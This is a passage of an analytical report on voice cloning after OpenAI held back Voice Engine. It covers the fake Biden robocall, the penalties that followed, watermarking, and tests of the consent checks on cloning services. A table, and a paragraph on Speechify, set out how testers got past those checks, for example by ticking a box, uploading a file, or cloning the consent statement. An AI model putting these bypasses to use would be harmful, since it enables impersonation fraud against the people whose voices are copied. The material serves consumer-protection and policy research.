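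On 31 July OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio. It also extended a public verification tool to detect OpenAI's signals in audio files, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). In 2024 OpenAI had claimed only that it could trace Voice Engine's audio itself, whereas the tool also let outsiders, such as journalists, check suspicious GPT-Live recordings.

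Developers gained access to GPT-Live on 10 September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still directed anyone who wanted a custom voice to the company's sales staff. By October, OpenAI had opened another route, prompt-to-voice, to all API customers. The developer describes a voice, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and OpenAI's software creates it. This needs no recording or consent sentence. Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100 of these voices, five times the limit for voices made from recordings.

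OpenAI thus let every developer create new voices but required approval to copy a voice from a recording. The distinction is reasonable, because a description of someone's accent, pitch and pace fits thousands of people and is a very poor substitute for 15 seconds of their speech.

A user could still adjust the description until the voice resembled a particular person, and the Sky dispute had shown how much trouble a resemblance can cause even without a recording of that person. OpenAI tells developers not to request the voice of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and does not allow children's voices. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, forbid customers to use the feature to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The terms also exclude the feature from OpenAI's promise to cover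 certain legal claims against customers, so a customer whose prompted voice sounds like a famous actor may have to pay for any resulting claim.

### The end of the 2023 speech models

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that on 6 January 2027 it would shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, the two text-to-speech models it had sold since November 2023. The newer gpt-4o-mini-tts will close on the same day. OpenAI recommends that developers move to gpt-realtime-2.1-mini. Because that model is made for live conversation, OpenAI's sample code has to instruct it to read the text aloud "without adding commentary".

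The old models' simplicity was useful to some customers. Jason Snell, who produces an audio newsletter, wrote in Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) that he had chosen one of OpenAI's least advanced voices because it did not omit, rewrite or invent text. He switched to an ElevenLabs model and now has software transcribe every recording to check the words. The app Listen Later, which turns saved articles into podcasts, had built its whole business on the same voices, and many of its users are visually impaired.

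OpenAI has said that Voice Engine powered the speech service it launched in 2023, so the shutdown probably ends the model's public use. But OpenAI has not announced Voice Engine's retirement, and it may have changed the technology behind tts-1 since the launch. It could also keep the model for internal testing or for a few partners. Microsoft began offering the same voices on Azure in 2024 and may follow a different timetable.

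## Voice cloning outside OpenAI while Voice Engine was held back

Holding back Voice Engine could not stop the start-ups that already sold voice cloning, some of them, as Fortune noted, to the general public. If a fraudster could use one of those services instead, OpenAI's restraint may have prevented very little. The fake Biden call of January 2024 is a good test of this objection because the public record shows who made it, which tool they used and what it cost.

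### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and urged Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) gives the full script and puts the number of calls at nearly 10,000.

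Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging them. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied involvement. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, made the audio with ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic voices. He showed NBC News his text messages, call logs and payment records. According to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*, the job took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The $150 that many reports mention was his fee.

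KION reported that Carpenter had imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer before the Biden audio. ElevenLabs said it deactivated the account behind the Biden audio, but the calls had already gone out.

The call went out two months before OpenAI's decision, so the decision could not have prevented it. Carpenter, a freelancer with an interest in new technology, needed only an ordinary commercial product to make the call.

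### What the law punished

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) unanimously adopted a ruling against AI-generated voices in robocalls. It based the ruling on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which already restricted robocalls with artificial or prerecorded voices, generally requiring the consent of the person called. The ruling did not restrict making voice clones or selling cloning software.

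The penalties that followed also mostly concerned the calls. In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million for spoofing, or falsifying the number shown on the recipient's phone. He had made the calls seem to come from a prominent local Democrat. The FCC imposed the fine that September. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million after the FCC had first sought $2 million (WBUR, 2024).

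In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 11 felony counts of voter suppression and all 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned its date, and that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

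Kramer lost the civil case because he did not appear. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued him and three companies that helped distribute the calls, but not ElevenLabs. In November 2025 a federal judge awarded each voter $7,500, which was $500 under the telephone law plus $2,000 under state election law, with the total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The judge also banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that he would not pay. He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

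The phone company paid, but the man who organised the scheme avoided conviction and was still defying both orders to pay almost two years later. These outcomes might not greatly discourage someone considering a similar stunt, which puts more of the burden of prevention on the companies that supply the voices.

### How carefully other companies checked

ElevenLabs tightened its rules for politicians' voices. In May 2024, two months after the Voice Engine announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six cloning tools. Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that ElevenLabs blocked the cloning of American and British politicians' voices, while other tools did not. OpenAI had proposed a similar no-go voice list in March, but ElevenLabs was applying its restrictions to a product already on sale. One company's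 safeguards could only do so much, since anyone ElevenLabs turned away could try the other services.

Private individuals had much less protection. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six services, summarised in Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. The testers took existing audio of one of the organisation's employees and tried to clone the voice with each service. IT Brew (2025) described what stood in their way:

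| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | How the testers could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time for the first clone | Play a recording aloud |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Clone the statement with another tool |

The Resemble AI clone was not "compelling", so making the testers play a recording aloud at least made the result worse. Descript's check was the best of the six, and NBC Miami called it somewhat effective. The check is similar to the consent recording that OpenAI later required, and has the same weakness.

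The test showed that a year after OpenAI held back Voice Engine, a person who wanted to clone someone's voice without permission could use at least four companies that accepted a user's claim to have it. The test used one person's voice, which is enough to establish that a check is missing but is weak evidence of how good the clones are in general. It also does not show how often criminals used these services.

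Cloning a voice with Speechify was still easy in July 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By then the service asked for a clip of five to 60 seconds and gave the speaker a script to read. But the students found that it accepted any words, and that they could skip the script by uploading a file. After that they only had to tick a box. The cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually.

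The students then cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and used it to deliver the New Hampshire message word for word. They also generated familiar scam calls, including one from a crying grandchild asking for bail money. The complaint is an advocate's document, and Speechify might dispute its legal claims, but the demonstration is hard to argue with. It showed that a paying customer could still recreate the original call two and a half years later, despite the publicity and litigation that followed.

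### Google sells cloning, and open models need no seller

Google went further than OpenAI in opening voice cloning to developers. On 23 September 2026 it released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which can copy a voice from a 30-second sample. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reported that the user must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent. Google's system checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings before it creates the voice.

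That is essentially OpenAI's procedure for Custom Voices, apparently without the first step of applying through the sales staff. Google offered the model through its API and AI Studio, its website for developers. Without a person reviewing each customer, the procedure relies more on the automatic match.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that Google blocked voice replication in AI Studio in the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, among other places. Privacy law is probably one reason, as Texas and Illinois both regulate the collection of voiceprints.

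These checks do not bind people who run the software themselves. Someone who has downloaded an open model such as Tortoise can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio without an account or a consent recording, and no company can revoke their access. The researcher who wrote the Consumer Reports study conceded to The Register's Claburn that open-source cloning complicates matters, but still wanted companies to improve their safeguards. That seems right, because installing an open model takes some skill and patience, and many people who would misuse a website will not bother.

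### OpenAI's four steps by 2026

If voice cloning was going to spread anyway, OpenAI's March 2024 advice to the rest of society may matter more than its decision to hold back Voice Engine. Progress on that advice has been uneven.

OpenAI wanted banks to phase out the use of voice to verify customers' identities. The FCC's ruling doesn't require this, because it only governs who may place calls with an artificial voice. Meanwhile, voice-cloning attacks have become more convincing. Rahul Sood, chief product officer of the security company Pindrop, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that the pace of such fraud and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". He listed the takeover of customers' accounts through call centres among the threats to companies. Pindrop sells protection against such scams, so Sood has an interest in raising the alarm, but OpenAI gave banks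 much the same warning.

Legal protection for people's voices has advanced mostly in individual American states. The Consumer Federation of America cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act and "digital forgery" statutes in Pennsylvania and Washington as recent laws against unauthorised AI impersonation. Google's list of blocked regions suggests that local law can also change what a company sells and where. But the protection is uneven and faces opposition. In late 2025 President Trump was considering pressuring states to stop regulating AI, and the attorneys general of 36 states wrote to Congress to defend their laws. The uniform rules for all companies that Schaake asked for in 2024 would be difficult to achieve through state laws alone.

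**Public education.** Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly triple the 2020 figure, according to FTC data cited in the Consumer Federation's complaint. These scams made up one in three fraud reports to the agency. The figures cover every kind of impersonation, including plain text messages, so they don't show how much voice cloning contributed. They suggest that public warnings have not kept up with imposters.

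It is also unclear how much a well-informed listener can do. All three voters who sued Kramer realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. But people who sue over a fake call are not a random sample, and a president telling his own supporters not to vote is suspicious in itself. A faked call from a panicked relative would be harder to recognise. Hany Farid and Visar Berisha, an engineering researcher at Arizona State University, told IT Brew that individuals could realistically do very little to protect themselves against malicious cloning.

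Tracing where audio comes from is the step with the clearest technical progress. Google says every clip from its Gemini audio models carries a SynthID watermark. It also labels copied voices with C2PA content credentials, a standard way to record a file's origin. OpenAI had adopted SynthID for supported GPT-Live audio two months earlier, so two of the largest AI companies now use the same watermark for at least some of the speech their models generate.

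A watermark can only identify audio from a company that adds one. If a checking tool finds no mark, the recording may be real, or it may come from an open model or a less careful service. A voter who answers a phone call has no file to check. Berisha expects people eventually to trust only recordings that carry proof of where they came from. That would guard against unmarked clones, but nearly everyone who makes genuine recordings would need to take part.

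### Would another cloning service have made a difference?

Solid evidence supports the view that OpenAI's restraint changed little. Carpenter's one-dollar clone shows that cloning was cheap and easy before the decision, and the Consumer Reports test and the Speechify complaint show that it was still easy in 2025 and 2026. A determined fraudster turned away by OpenAI would have needed perhaps an afternoon to find another tool. Even in 2023, a quarter of the 7,000 people surveyed by the security company McAfee said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. That figure is unreliable, since many people may know the same victim and victims can't always tell whether a voice was artificial, but AI voice scams clearly did not depend on OpenAI.

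This argument overlooks the many people who would misuse a cloned voice if a tool were at hand but would not go looking for one. Someone who wants to embarrass a classmate may never open an account with a specialist service, but might well try a feature in an app already on their phone. OpenAI's unusual reach, which CNN pointed out in 2024, therefore matters most for casual misuse. The deepfakes that users made as soon as OpenAI put a less restrictive image generator into ChatGPT are some indirect evidence for this.

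Price might have mattered too, though not for a single recording. OpenAI's prices for preset voices started at 1.5 cents per thousand characters. At that rate, generating the fake Biden script of about 550 characters would have cost less than a cent, a trivial saving on the dollar it cost Carpenter. But generating 10,000 versions, each naming a different voter, would have cost only about $80. Cheap speech makes personalised deception affordable in bulk, and a large new supplier could have pushed prices down across the market.

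Reach and price are much stronger reasons against opening the feature to every developer, or to everyone in ChatGPT, than against the small launch OpenAI cancelled. However, some of the developers OpenAI chose for that launch might have offered cloning to their own customers.

Settling the matter would require data on which tools criminals use, and there is little of it. The FTC's totals measure money lost and don't show which software produced the voice. Even in the New Hampshire case, reporters learned how the audio was made largely because Carpenter came forward and showed them.
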